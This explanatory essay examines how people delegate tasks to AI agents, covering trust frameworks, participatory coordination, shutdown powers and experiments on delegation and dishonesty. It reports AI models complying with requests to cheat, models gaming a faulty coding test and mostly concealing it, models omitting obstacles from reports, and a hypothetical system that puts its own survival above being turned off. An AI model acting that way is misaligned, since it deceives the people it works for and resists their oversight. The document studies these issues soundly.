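The YUTPA framework is Nevejan's tool for analysing these situations. According to *About the YUTPA framework*, she first formulated it in her doctoral dissertation, *Presence and the Design of Trust*. The name stands for "being with You in Unity of Time, Place and Action", and the four dimensions are time, place, action and relation, which is the "You" in the name. People once dealt with each other mostly at the same time and in the same place. Technology separates these dimensions, and people then decide whether to trust someone by making trade-offs between them.

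The table applies the four dimensions to a homeowner who is deciding whether to let a shared program schedule her battery.

| Dimension | What it includes | What the homeowner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long people engage, and whether their rhythms fit together | Has the program kept its promises for some months, and can I predict when it will charge? |
| Place | Physical surroundings and where each participant is | Do the other owners live on my street, or do I know them only through an app? |
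| Action | What each participant can do, including negotiate | Can I change tonight's schedule if I need power early tomorrow? |
| Relation | Role, reputation, engagement and shared meaning | Who runs the program, and do they see me as a neighbour or as a customer? |

A weak answer in one row may be tolerable if the others are strong. She might accept a program run from another country if it had worked well for a year and she could override it. Designers can also use the framework to see what they could strengthen when they can't bring people together in one place. But the framework doesn't weight the dimensions, so two designers could fill in the same table and disagree about whether she should join.

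The evidence behind this work is suggestive at best. *Time Design for Building Trust* draws on interviews with 24 professionals, including designers, artists and systems engineers, about how technology had changed their work. The findings concern collaboration between people. Nevejan and Brazier argue that duration, synchronisation and rhythm matter for software agents too, but they didn't build a participatory system and compare it with one that used ordinary assignment.

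### Working through the traffic example

Nevejan and Brazier's main example is TomTom, which suggests routes and tells drivers about traffic jams and ways around them. Drivers also supply data, through devices that report their speed. Nevejan and Brazier write that "traffic jams dissolve" because each driver changes route to save time.

A simple traffic model illustrates how this could work, though it leaves some things out. Suppose 3,000 people drive from one town to another each morning. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The side road takes 25 minutes plus one minute for every 200 cars.

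| Cars on main road | Cars on side road | Main road, minutes | Side road, minutes | Average, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 40 | 25 if empty | 40 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 25 | 32.5 | 28.75 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 10 if empty | 40 | 40 |

Without information, everybody takes the main road and needs 40 minutes. Once drivers learn that the side road is quicker, they move to it until both roads take 30 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Everyone saves ten minutes without anyone assigning a task, so local coordination works here as described. The main road is still jammed, since it would take 10 minutes if empty, but the delay has fallen by a third, from 30 minutes to 20.

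The third row has a lower average, but reaching it would require another 500 drivers to move to the side road, where the trip would take 32.5 minutes, compared with 25 on the main road. They would go back if they acted in their own interest. A dispatcher with authority over 3,000 delivery vans could send half of them down each road. When interests conflict, participation can therefore give a worse total than assignment by somebody in charge, although the difference here is only 1.25 minutes per driver.

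The last row shows what can happen if everyone acts on the same report. All 3,000 drivers see that the side road is quicker and take it, creating a new jam and leaving the main road empty. After the next report, they all go back. A service can avoid this by recommending the side road to only a third of the drivers. This must be the sort of thing Nevejan and Brazier mean by "certain rules", though they don't specify the rules for this example. But then a company decides which third, and drivers pursue their own interests through a program the company wrote.

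A driver who uses the service but turns off reporting gets the same information while contributing nothing. If enough drivers do this, the reports become unreliable for all of them. The system also affects people who do not participate in it. Residents of the side road now have 1,000 more cars passing their homes each morning, and the drivers coordinate locally without considering them.

### Is it a kind of assignment?

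The 2009 abstract calls participation "a new type of assignment", but the later descriptions make this less clear. Nobody gives a driver the task of reducing traffic, and a driver who takes the slow road out of habit hasn't failed at a task. Yet the system has a mission, and somebody presumably chose it and the rules.

The formal difference from mandating is in who has to aim at the result. Let M be the set of outcomes that fulfil the mission. A designer who mandates would give M to an assignee as its set of acceptable outcomes. A designer of a participatory system chooses rules R such that, when participants 1 to n each pick the policy that suits them best under R, the joint result

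out(π₁, ..., πₙ, e)

falls in M. The participants need not know what M is. Economists call this kind of problem mechanism design. The word "assignment" therefore fits the network as a whole, which has a mission, much better than it fits any one participant.

A different account of participation is closer to assignment. In *Participation in Smart Systems*, Thürmel describes participants who communicate within an organised structure while pursuing a predefined goal. Thürmel notes that in most current applications the designers have "hard-wired" the software agents' commitment to that goal. Such agents do aim at M, so they have something close to a shared mandate. Thürmel says they gain more freedom if their commitment can change while they work.

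Thürmel also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. People can cooperate because each of them benefits, or because they owe it to one another. Thürmel thinks current software agents can manage the first kind but not necessarily the second. The battery programs might take turns for as long as that was cheapest. If one program later found a way to charge at midnight without paying the higher local price, only the rules would stop it, because it would have no sense of letting the neighbours down.

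### Could many small assignments replace it?

A sceptic could argue that participation is just many ordinary assignments that nobody has written down. Energy communities offer some support for this view. *Presence as Value for Design* says that their members need data on use, prices and availability, and depend on service-level agreements with one another, each of which is in effect a small mandate.

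But agreements between pairs of homes wouldn't protect the cable, because any two of the hundred homes can charge at the same time without trouble. The problem appears only when a 41st battery starts charging, so a rule has to refer to the whole street. The owners could create 40 permits and tell each program to charge only while it holds one. Each program would then have a decision rule, so the sceptic's rewriting would work.

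But the rewritten rules only suit one set of members. If 50 more homes join, ordinary use rises to 150 kW, leaving room for only 30 batteries to charge at a time. If 70 of the original homes leave, the remaining 30 can all charge at midnight without permits. Somebody has to keep rewriting the rules, and a list of assignments doesn't specify who may do so or how the members agree. Nevejan and Brazier's *Presence as value in Design for Values* treats these questions as part of the design, with governance and participation structures that members can amend over time.

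The two descriptions seem to apply at different levels. Each battery program works for an owner who gave it a rule or an outcome, and ordinary assignment describes that well. The owners, rather than their programs, join, bargain, amend the rules and leave. Participation describes the owners' dealings with one another, but they still have to tell each program what to do. Nevejan and Brazier would probably resist this division, because they want to count some systems as participants in their own right.

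### Can a system have interests?

If a participant steers towards its own well-being and survival, a system must have some well-being of its own to be a participant. In a weak sense, many systems do. A battery program can keep the charge between 20% and 90% because going outside that range wears the battery out, and one could call this its interest. An interest of this kind is enough for the price scheme on the street. But a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature has one too, so having such an interest can't be what makes something a member of a community.

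Nevejan and Brazier go further in places. They report an idea from their interviews that an autonomous system with an authentic presence must be able to influence its own well-being and survival, and even to organise its own destruction. They call the idea interesting but don't say how to tell whether things are going well for a system, as opposed to for the people who use it.

Nevejan's position paper treats an autonomous system as a full participant, partly because people readily accept cash machines and cars into their daily lives as long as the machines work. But she also describes a large difference in how people and systems respond to mistakes. People feel guilt or shame, so they correct themselves and seek forgiveness. A system registers what she calls a "no match", a neutral result that doesn't by itself change its behaviour. A homeowner who blacked out the street would probably apologise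 and charge later the next night. Her program would log a failed charge and start again at midnight, unless a designer had given it some other response.

In their joint papers, Nevejan and Brazier are more doubtful that agents can be witnesses. To be a witness in the full sense, a participant must be able to respond to others and take responsibility for how the interaction develops. Nevejan and Brazier think agents can be said to take responsibility for their actions, but question whether anyone can hold agents responsible for what happens next. They conclude that agents can't meet the requirement, because it includes feelings and responsibility for those feelings. They then suggest that a well-designed engagement may not need agents to meet it. In later work, they conclude from the interviews that systems don't witness at all, though people witness what systems do.

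If that is right, participation is unequal. A person can object, feel let down and leave, while a system can at most behave in ways that allow for these responses. The inequality may be acceptable or even desirable. A system that really put its own survival first would be worrying to have in charge of a street's electricity supply, because its interest in staying on could conflict with the residents' interest in turning it off.

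Bohorquez and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the people, asking how one can tell whether somebody participates by choice or because automated systems, or those who control them, leave no alternative. They compare this with migration, where even people who moved voluntarily often wonder whether they had a choice. A driver can switch off the navigation service. A homeowner can leave the charging scheme but still shares the cable, and the radiologist can't decline the software's referrals without giving up her job. The woman whose assistant booked the doctor's appointment never joined anything that concerned her health. Participation describes the drivers much better than it describes her or the radiologist.

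### Who can stop the whole?

An assigner can usually withdraw a task, but in a participatory system there may be nobody who can. Ferreira separates two powers. Whoever authorized an agent can revoke its authority to act for them, while its owner can shut it down. These may be different parties, as when a company runs an assistant for a customer. He wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. On the street with the batteries, this would give a hundred people the power to shut down their own agents. To cut the load from 600 kW to 300, 60 of them would have to do so at midnight, when most are asleep.

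In their accounts of local coordination, time design and YUTPA, Nevejan and Brazier don't say who should be able to stop a whole network. They ask designers to plan how an engagement ends, but that covers a participant leaving while the rest of the network carries on. TU Delft's project description *Design and management of networked Autonomous Systems* lists as a research question which control structures work best within and between the levels of such a network.

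Even where someone has the power to stop everything, using it can do harm. If the navigation company switched off its service, the 3,000 drivers would still be on the road, and the next morning they might all return to the 40-minute jam. The network company can cut power to the street, but that turns off the lights and fridges as well as the chargers. A switch that paused only the batteries would be much better. The owners would have to agree to it when they joined, which would give somebody authority over all their batteries, at least in an emergency.

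## What trust each form requires

Anyone who assigns a task takes a risk, since the assignee may do it badly or in a way nobody wanted. Agreeing to a switch that could pause every battery on the street would carry a similar risk, because it would mean trusting whoever controlled the switch. Stating only an outcome often requires more trust than prescribing rules, as many people assume, but rules also require trust, including trust in the person who wrote them.

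### Reliance and trust

Relying on a system means depending on it to behave in a certain way. Trusting it means accepting the risk of depending on it because of one's beliefs about its abilities and aims. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use automatic systems too much or too little, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust the program that manages the web servers but not use it, because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. She may also rely on a program she distrusts because nobody else is awake to do the job.

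*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes trust as a set of beliefs about a particular assignee and a particular task. The main ones are that the assignee is competent and that it will do what the assigner needs. If the assignee has intentions, the assigner must also believe that it is willing and won't change its mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against economists who reduce trust to an estimated probability of success. They give the example of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a classmate, and who asks what the boy is like rather than asking for a probability.

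They do give a formula, but each factor in it measures the strength of a belief:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity is how sure the assigner is that circumstances will let the action reach the goal. Ability is how sure the assigner is that the assignee can perform the action, and willingness is how sure the assigner is that the assignee will perform it. The formula assumes that the three are independent. Here are some invented values for the server manager.

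| Task | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given by rules | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Given by outcome | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The totals are the same, but the doubts are about different things. When the operator gives rules, she mainly doubts that the actions she chose will keep pages fast, and a better program wouldn't help with that. When she gives an outcome, the program can choose an action that suits the circumstances, so she mostly doubts the program itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue more generally that two assigners facing the same overall risk may decide differently, depending on where the risk comes from, and will need different remedies.

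### What the assigner has to believe

Lee and See identify three bases for trust. Performance is what a system does, including its past record. Process is how it works, and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. In trust between people, the nearest equivalents are ability, integrity and benevolence. For the web servers, the operator would need to believe roughly the following.

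| Basis | Task given by rules | Task given by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The program measures processor use correctly and applies the rules every time | The program has kept pages fast in conditions like these |
| Process | The rules lead to fast pages | The program plans well and avoids methods the operator would reject |
| Purpose | Whoever wrote the rules wanted what the operator wants | The program pursues what the operator meant, and its designers built it for this kind of job |

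Delegating therefore requires trust in both the rules and their faithful execution. When the database slowed down, the operator was right to trust the program's execution but wrong to trust the rules. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) makes the same distinction for a supervisor and a subordinate. If an instruction has bad consequences, the subordinate may trust the supervisor less, but the supervisor has no reason to trust the subordinate less.

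Mandating also takes trust in the assignee's judgement, its grasp of the intent and its restraint over means. Judgement is the ability to find a method that works. Grasp of the intent is harder to assess, because an assignee can depart from its instructions in several helpful ways. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish doing exactly what the assigner asked, doing more, and reaching the same result by a different plan. In the most extreme case, which they call hyper-critical help, the assignee serves an interest the assigner overlooked and doesn't fully deliver the requested result. A server manager would do this if it let ordinary pages miss the 200-millisecond target to keep the payment page working, and the operator might be pleased or angry. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that a more intelligent and autonomous assignee is less passively obedient, so its solution is more likely to differ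 from the one the assigner expected. Better judgement can therefore make understanding the intent more important.

Restraint is separate from competence, because a good result doesn't show that the assigner would have accepted the method. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) had 20 university students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, students regretted delegating the task even if they rated the output as successful. They objected that the agent had gone beyond what they would have authorised. An email task with moderate stakes reduced their trust more than a high-stakes task whose result they could verify. Pochampally suggests this was because the action was both irreversible and visible to other people. The sample is small, but the finding fits the distinction between competence and restraint.

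Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had so far never deliberately misled a supervisor into thinking they were complying while they pursued other goals. He counted this as one of the main advantages of giving tasks to machines rather than people. METR has since found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found that later models sometimes left known obstacles out of their reports. Whether or not those models intended to mislead anyone, an assigner can no longer take their honesty for granted.

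### Does mandating always take more trust?

Lee and See find that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on procedures, and more where people replace fixed procedures with expectations about what others can achieve. A mandate makes that replacement, which is a good reason to think it requires more trust than a fixed procedure does.

Procedures still leave some risk, part of which now depends on whoever wrote them. If the operator got her rules from a hosting company, she is still trusting its engineers to have understood her site. She may have good grounds for that trust. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they don't know because of the training and regulation behind the profession, and a contract that made the company accountable for bad rules would also help. *How to Delegate More Effectively*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a similar choice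 for managers and separates trust in people from trust in process. The article, which was written by consultants, reports that they have seen many trustworthy people fail at a task because the process was underdeveloped.

The operator may not gain much by writing the rules herself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people decide whether to hand over a task by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. An operator who doubts her knowledge of databases therefore has a reason to hand over the servers. But if she writes the rules for managing them, any gaps in her knowledge carry over into the rules.

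The trust an assigner needs also depends on how much harm failures do. The following figures are invented, and they count the harm from one ordinary failure under delegating as one unit.

| In 1,000 cases | Delegating | Mandating |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go right | 935 | 980 |
| Failures | 65 | 20 |
| Cost of each failure | 1 | 5 |
| Total loss | 65 | 100 |

In this example, mandating fails 20 times in 1,000 and delegating fails 65 times, but mandating causes more total loss because each of its failures does five times the damage. This could happen if a program that chooses its own methods can do damage that rules would have prevented. Mandating would cause less total loss if each of its failures did less than 3.25 times the damage of a delegating failure. At five times the damage, mandating does better only if it fails fewer than 13 times in 1,000, so the operator needs grounds to expect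 success more than 98.7% of the time. If a mandating failure did no more damage than a delegating one, a 93.5% success rate would be enough to match delegating.

An assigner can therefore reduce the trust that a mandate requires without improving the assignee. If a spending cap and protected backups cut the loss per mandating failure from 5 to 3 and cause no new failures, the total loss falls to 60 and mandating becomes the better choice, even though the program is no more reliable. Castelfranchi and Falcone make the general point that the safer the circumstances, the less an assigner has to trust the assignee.

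The form with the lower total cost isn't always the better choice. Suppose 19 of the 20 mandating failures cost 1 each and the other costs 41. The total is again 60, less than the 65 for delegating. But a small company that couldn't survive a loss of 40 might reasonably delegate with rules anyway, as long as the rules couldn't cause a loss that large. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, an assigner may set a threshold of acceptable damage that applies however unlikely the damage is and however large the possible gain.

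Too little trust also causes losses. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that overconfident assigners leave too much open, so the assignee has to make plans beyond its ability. Assigners with too little confidence specify too much, which wastes the assignee's competence and local knowledge. If the loss from each mandating failure in the example were only 2, an operator who insisted on rules out of distrust would lose 65 instead of 40.

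### How each form can earn trust

Rules have an advantage at the start because people can inspect them before the program handles any requests. The operator can ask another engineer to look for gaps, and can run the rules on last year's traffic to see what the program would have done. The old records don't show how the site would have responded to different actions, but this test would probably have revealed the problem with slow databases if a database had slowed down that year. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe rule-bound systems as highly predictable except when they malfunction, and an autonomous agent that is still learning as quite unpredictable.

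A mandate gives the operator less to inspect, so she relies more on a record of outcomes, which she can get only by giving the program some work. It is sensible to start where failure would do little harm, for example with two servers and a requirement that she approve each plan. Lee and See describe a study of operators adapting to new technology, whose trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. An operator who reads rules can start by understanding how the program works.

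People seem to give a lot of weight to a system's track record. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, with four or five responses per task in each of two versions of the survey. Willingness to hand a task to AI was most closely associated with belief in the machine's ability and belief that it would protect the person's interests. It was not strongly associated with the need to understand the machine's reasons. The survey measured stated preferences and predates today's agents.

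Relying on the record alone is risky. Lee and See conclude that trust is fragile when it has a single basis, and that it is sturdier when people understand an agent's motives than when they know only that it has been reliable. A record can also be misleading. A server manager that rejected every complicated search could still show the operator months of perfect scores. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the model or database changes, because it describes the program and site as they were before.

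Miller argues that giving a subordinate a task can itself make the supervisor's trust more accurate. A supervisor who calls a play, as in Playbook, has told the subordinate what counts as doing it. If the result is wrong, the supervisor can check whether the subordinate received the instruction, understood its terms in the same way, and was able to carry it out. Having given the instruction, the supervisor also knows what to watch for. In Miller's example, an anaesthesiologist in charge of several subordinates reviews their plans at the start, gets periodic updates and accepts interruptions only for significant departures from what was expected.

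A play also depends on unstated conditions, like the laws of war for the officer with orders to reach a bridge. Miller calls this shared background a "backplane". The supervisor has to assume that the subordinate has it, and may be wrong. Miller recommends that a machine raise a concern before carrying out a play that conflicts with the backplane, such as one that would leave an aircraft dangerously low on fuel. An operator who saw the server manager ask before skipping a backup would learn something about its restraint that she couldn't learn from how fast pages load.

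### The ladder of trust

An assigner could adjust an assignment gradually as a program's record builds up. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) propose that people and machines working in a team keep a running score of their trust in one another. The score depends on capability, predictability and integrity, which here includes putting the team's goals ahead of one's own and staying within legal and ethical limits. If the most suitable teammate for a job has a low score, the team may give the job to the next most suitable. An assigner could likewise move a program from rules towards a mandate as its score rises, and back after failures.

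Baber and colleagues tried the idea in a simulation with four software agents and no people. The agents start in one corner of a maze and find their way by following a wall. The team's goal is for all of them to escape by the shortest route, but agents may also have their own goals, such as collecting tokens. The patches that are tokens for one agent can trap others. The researchers rated each agent from 0 to 3 on four functions.

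| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

These ratings are assumptions about what each agent can do. As the agents went through the maze, a combined measure of trust rose and fell, as the ladder metaphor assumes. Baber and colleagues don't report the trust values or how many times they ran the simulation. The result suggests that software can keep such a score, but not that teams do better when they use it.

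The ratings also illustrate Castelfranchi and Falcone's complaint about single numbers. The collector and the neutral agent both score 9 in total, but the neutral agent can't gather tokens, and the collector helps its teammates much less. Choosing what to count is also difficult. In a related experiment, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) treats points from shared tasks as a sign of integrity and points from individual tasks as a sign of selfishness. But individual points may also show capability, so they can count both for and against a robot.

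### Evidence that trust was well placed

Luck can produce a good result, so a good result doesn't show that an assigner was right to trust the assignee. Lee and See propose comparing trust with what the system can do, and trust is well calibrated if the two match. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, didn't intervene when the automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People who trust a system too little may reject it even though it is useful, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

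Besides being calibrated on average, trust should change when capability changes, which Lee and See call resolution, and should be specific to a function and a time. Suppose the operator expects the server manager to succeed on 95% of days, whatever the conditions, and the results, which are invented here, are as follows.

| Kind of day | Days | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 79 | 99% |
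| Busy | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Database fault | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Her estimate is exactly right overall but badly wrong on the days when she most needs to step in. To find this out, she has to write down what she expects for each kind of day before she sees the results.

Someone who delegates a task can check her trust in the program by comparing its log with the rules, and her trust in the rules by comparing the results with what she wanted. If she treats these as one kind of trust, she may replace a program that follows the rules correctly, or keep rules that don't produce the results she wanted.

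Mandating needs more varied evidence. She can test the program's judgement by running it in unfamiliar conditions and using a measure it can't influence. She can test its grasp of the intent by giving it incomplete instructions, such as those that left out the payment page, and seeing whether it fills the gap sensibly or asks. She can see restraint only when a harmful shortcut is available and would help, so a year without a skipped backup proves little if skipping one would never have made pages faster.

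Good evidence of restraint accumulates slowly. If a program has had 1,000 independent chances to take a harmful shortcut and has taken none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each shortcut caused a loss of 100 units, as in the earlier example, that rate would mean losing 300 units over 1,000 cases, more than four times the loss from delegating. To bring the upper estimate down to 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 chances without a lapse. For damage that serious, she would do better to make the shortcut impossible.

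## What experiments show when people give rules or goals

An assignee may take a harmful shortcut on its own, but sometimes the assigner wants one and would rather not say so. A rule has to spell the shortcut out, whereas a goal can leave the machine to find it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tests whether this difference changes what people ask for. It reports 13 experiments in four main studies, the first two of which compare rules with goals directly.

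### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents, and they could report higher numbers than they saw. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

One group reported for themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently. The rules group entered a number for the program to report for each of the six possible rolls. The training-data group chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: one honest, one with some inflated numbers, and one in which every report was a 6. The goal group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

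In Study 1, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to the four groups. Study 2 had 801 people, and those in the three machine groups could report for themselves instead. About half used the machine, and for the machine groups the table counts only the people who did. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method of reporting | People in Study 1 | People in Study 2 | Share who were honest | Range in Study 1 | Range in Study 2 |
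|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 152 | 205 | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Machine, by rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Machine, by training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Machine, by goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives an honesty rate of 12–16% for the goal group, which agrees with the paper's dishonesty rates of 84–88%.

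People who gave rules were more honest than people who gave goals, but less honest than people who reported die rolls themselves. Honesty fell from 95% with self-reporting to 75% with rules, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. This may be because someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes a single decision, while someone reporting the rolls themselves has to lie again each time a low number comes up.

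### What the comparison isolates

Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people like to think of themselves as honest, which is difficult when they have to enter a false number for each roll. Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect on the reports, but the participant never has to state a falsehood. The result supports one of the arguments for delegating, that rules make it harder to ask for something dishonest without saying so openly.

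This measure of honesty may exaggerate the gap, though. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. The position next to "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating, even if the person choosing it thought of it as mostly accurate. If the steps were equal, that position would have added only about four cents.

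Random choice can't explain the whole result. It would have put 14% of the group at the profit end of the dial, but according to the press release, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as possible. Even a third of them would be 28% of the whole group. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Goals probably made people more dishonest, but the exact figure of 15% depends partly on the design of the dial.

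The reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. The rules group had to make six entries and the goal group only one, so the groups differed in effort as well as in how openly they had to cheat. Köbis and colleagues also predicted that more people would choose to use the machine when the instructions were vaguer, but this didn't happen. They found no clear pattern in participants' answers about guilt and other moral emotions.

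The dial sets the relative importance of two aims, much like Miller's "policy" for sharing bandwidth. It doesn't define an acceptable result, so it also isn't quite a mandate. The goal group couldn't set any limits either. Neither study tested an outcome with a limit, such as an instruction to earn as much as possible while reporting every roll truthfully.

These two studies measure the assigner's honesty, not the quality of the work. The program either carried out the rules exactly or adjusted the numbers until they reached the total set on the dial, so it needed no skill. It couldn't misunderstand the goal or find a better method than its assigner had in mind. The results therefore can't show whether specifying rules or specifying outcomes gets a job done better.

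People don't always behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people behaved more prosocially when they let artificial agents play for them in a game where everyone risks a loss if the group contributes too little. That game differs from the die-roll task, where the only way to earn more was to cheat.

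### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people now instruct AI systems in everyday language. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. The writers reported that 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as in the rules group, while independent raters judged that 40% did. The researchers found no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the person to.

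This result complicates the explanation that people cheat more when cheating feels less wrong. Participants who gave instructions in ordinary language were far more honest than the goal group, although Köbis and colleagues expected that being able to write vaguely would make cheating easier to request. They may have found it harder to put a dishonest wish into words than to turn a dial. But they were also different people following a different procedure, which included videos of honest and dishonest instructions.

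Study 3 doesn't repeat the comparison between rules and goals, because the researchers sorted the instructions by how much cheating they requested. "Report exactly what you see" is a rule, and "make me as much money as you can" is an outcome. Some instructions contain both, such as one in the press release that asks for as much money as possible and tells the assignee to cheat to get it.

To compare how people and machines respond to the same request, Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people as assignees and gave each four instructions to carry out. The assignees could earn five cents for every report that matched what the assigner wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The language model GPT-4 received the same instructions.

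Study 4 repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Of 993 participants, the researchers excluded 41 as probable bots and another 257 whose instructions made no sense for the task, mostly because they had misunderstood it. The remaining 695 asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and asked human assignees to declare 85.0%.

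The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives these rates of compliance when an assigner asked for as much cheating as possible.

| Task | Human assignees | Machine assignees |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

These machines are therefore a much weaker check on someone who assigns a dishonest task than another person would be. The difference remained when Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions written for humans with those written for machines, so it didn't depend on which the writer had in mind.

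In the tax game, however, human and machine assignees each declared all of the income 35% of the time when asked to declare none. But the people more often cheated less than the assigner wanted, declaring part of the income in 39% of responses, compared with 4% for the machines.

An assigner can also use a track record to choose an assignee that is likely to cheat. In a supplementary study, people saw records of past die-roll reports and preferred dishonest assignees, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

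### How far prohibitions help

Köbis and colleagues then passed the requests for full cheating to four models. With no added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The researchers tried three warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are wrong, another said that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest, and the last prohibited it outright: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt, which a developer writes and users don't see, or at the end of the assigner's message.

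All six versions led GPT-4 to report honestly in most cases. The other three models still usually cheated under every version except the prohibition at the end of the assigner's message. Across the models, that prohibition cut the odds of compliance by more than 99%, enough to reduce a compliance rate of 90% to about 7%.

The same version worked best in the tax game, where it cut the odds by about 94%. The other warnings also produced mostly honest reports in that game when they came at the end of the assigner's message, except with Llama 3.3. The task-specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

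These results support adding specific limits to an assignment, because a reminder to be good was much less effective than a ban on a specific act. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the ban, so the company running the service would have to add one to each request. For a job this simple, it would be safer to have a separate program copy the die rolls directly into the report.

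### Newer models and longer tasks

The tests of these warnings used models available in December 2024 and January 2025, which are now old. Newer models differ so much from one another that an average for "machines" would be of little use to an assigner. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put seven models in small teams and gave them a chance to cheat. With no message from a teammate about cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. An honest message from a teammate lowered DeepSeek's rate to 45%, and a dishonest one raised it to 98%. However, this experiment tested whether models cheat on their own initiative, and a model that never does so might still cheat when its assigner asks.

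A short test also may not predict what a model will do in longer work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) first asked models whether they would take shortcuts in a series of dilemmas, then gave them coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Across five models under different degrees of pressure, stated willingness to take shortcuts correlated only weakly with actual cheating (0.30). That estimate is imprecise, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

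In the coding tasks, the model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 episodes of cheating (27%). In the other episodes, an assigner who read the model's report would have had to find the problem some other way.

### Detailed instructions and success

There is some evidence on the quality of the work, but it comes from software tests, not from comparing people's instructions. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, comparing detailed and concise versions of the same instructions on 1,859 matched model-task pairs.

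| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with both versions | 426 |
| Succeeded only with concise instructions | 229 |
| Succeeded only with detailed instructions | 213 |
| Failed with both versions | 991 |

The agents succeeded 655 times (35%) with concise instructions and 639 times (34%) with detailed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the detailed instructions did make the agents follow the expected path more closely. This fits the formal difference between the two forms. The extra detail helps an assigner who needs a particular procedure, but may not help one who cares only about the result.

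However, concise instructions aren't necessarily mandates, and a list of steps isn't a set of decision rules for changing conditions. The average may also hide real differences between tasks. In 442 pairs, the result differed between the two versions of the instructions, almost equally often in each direction. Some of those differences would probably occur even if the same agent tried the same instruction twice.

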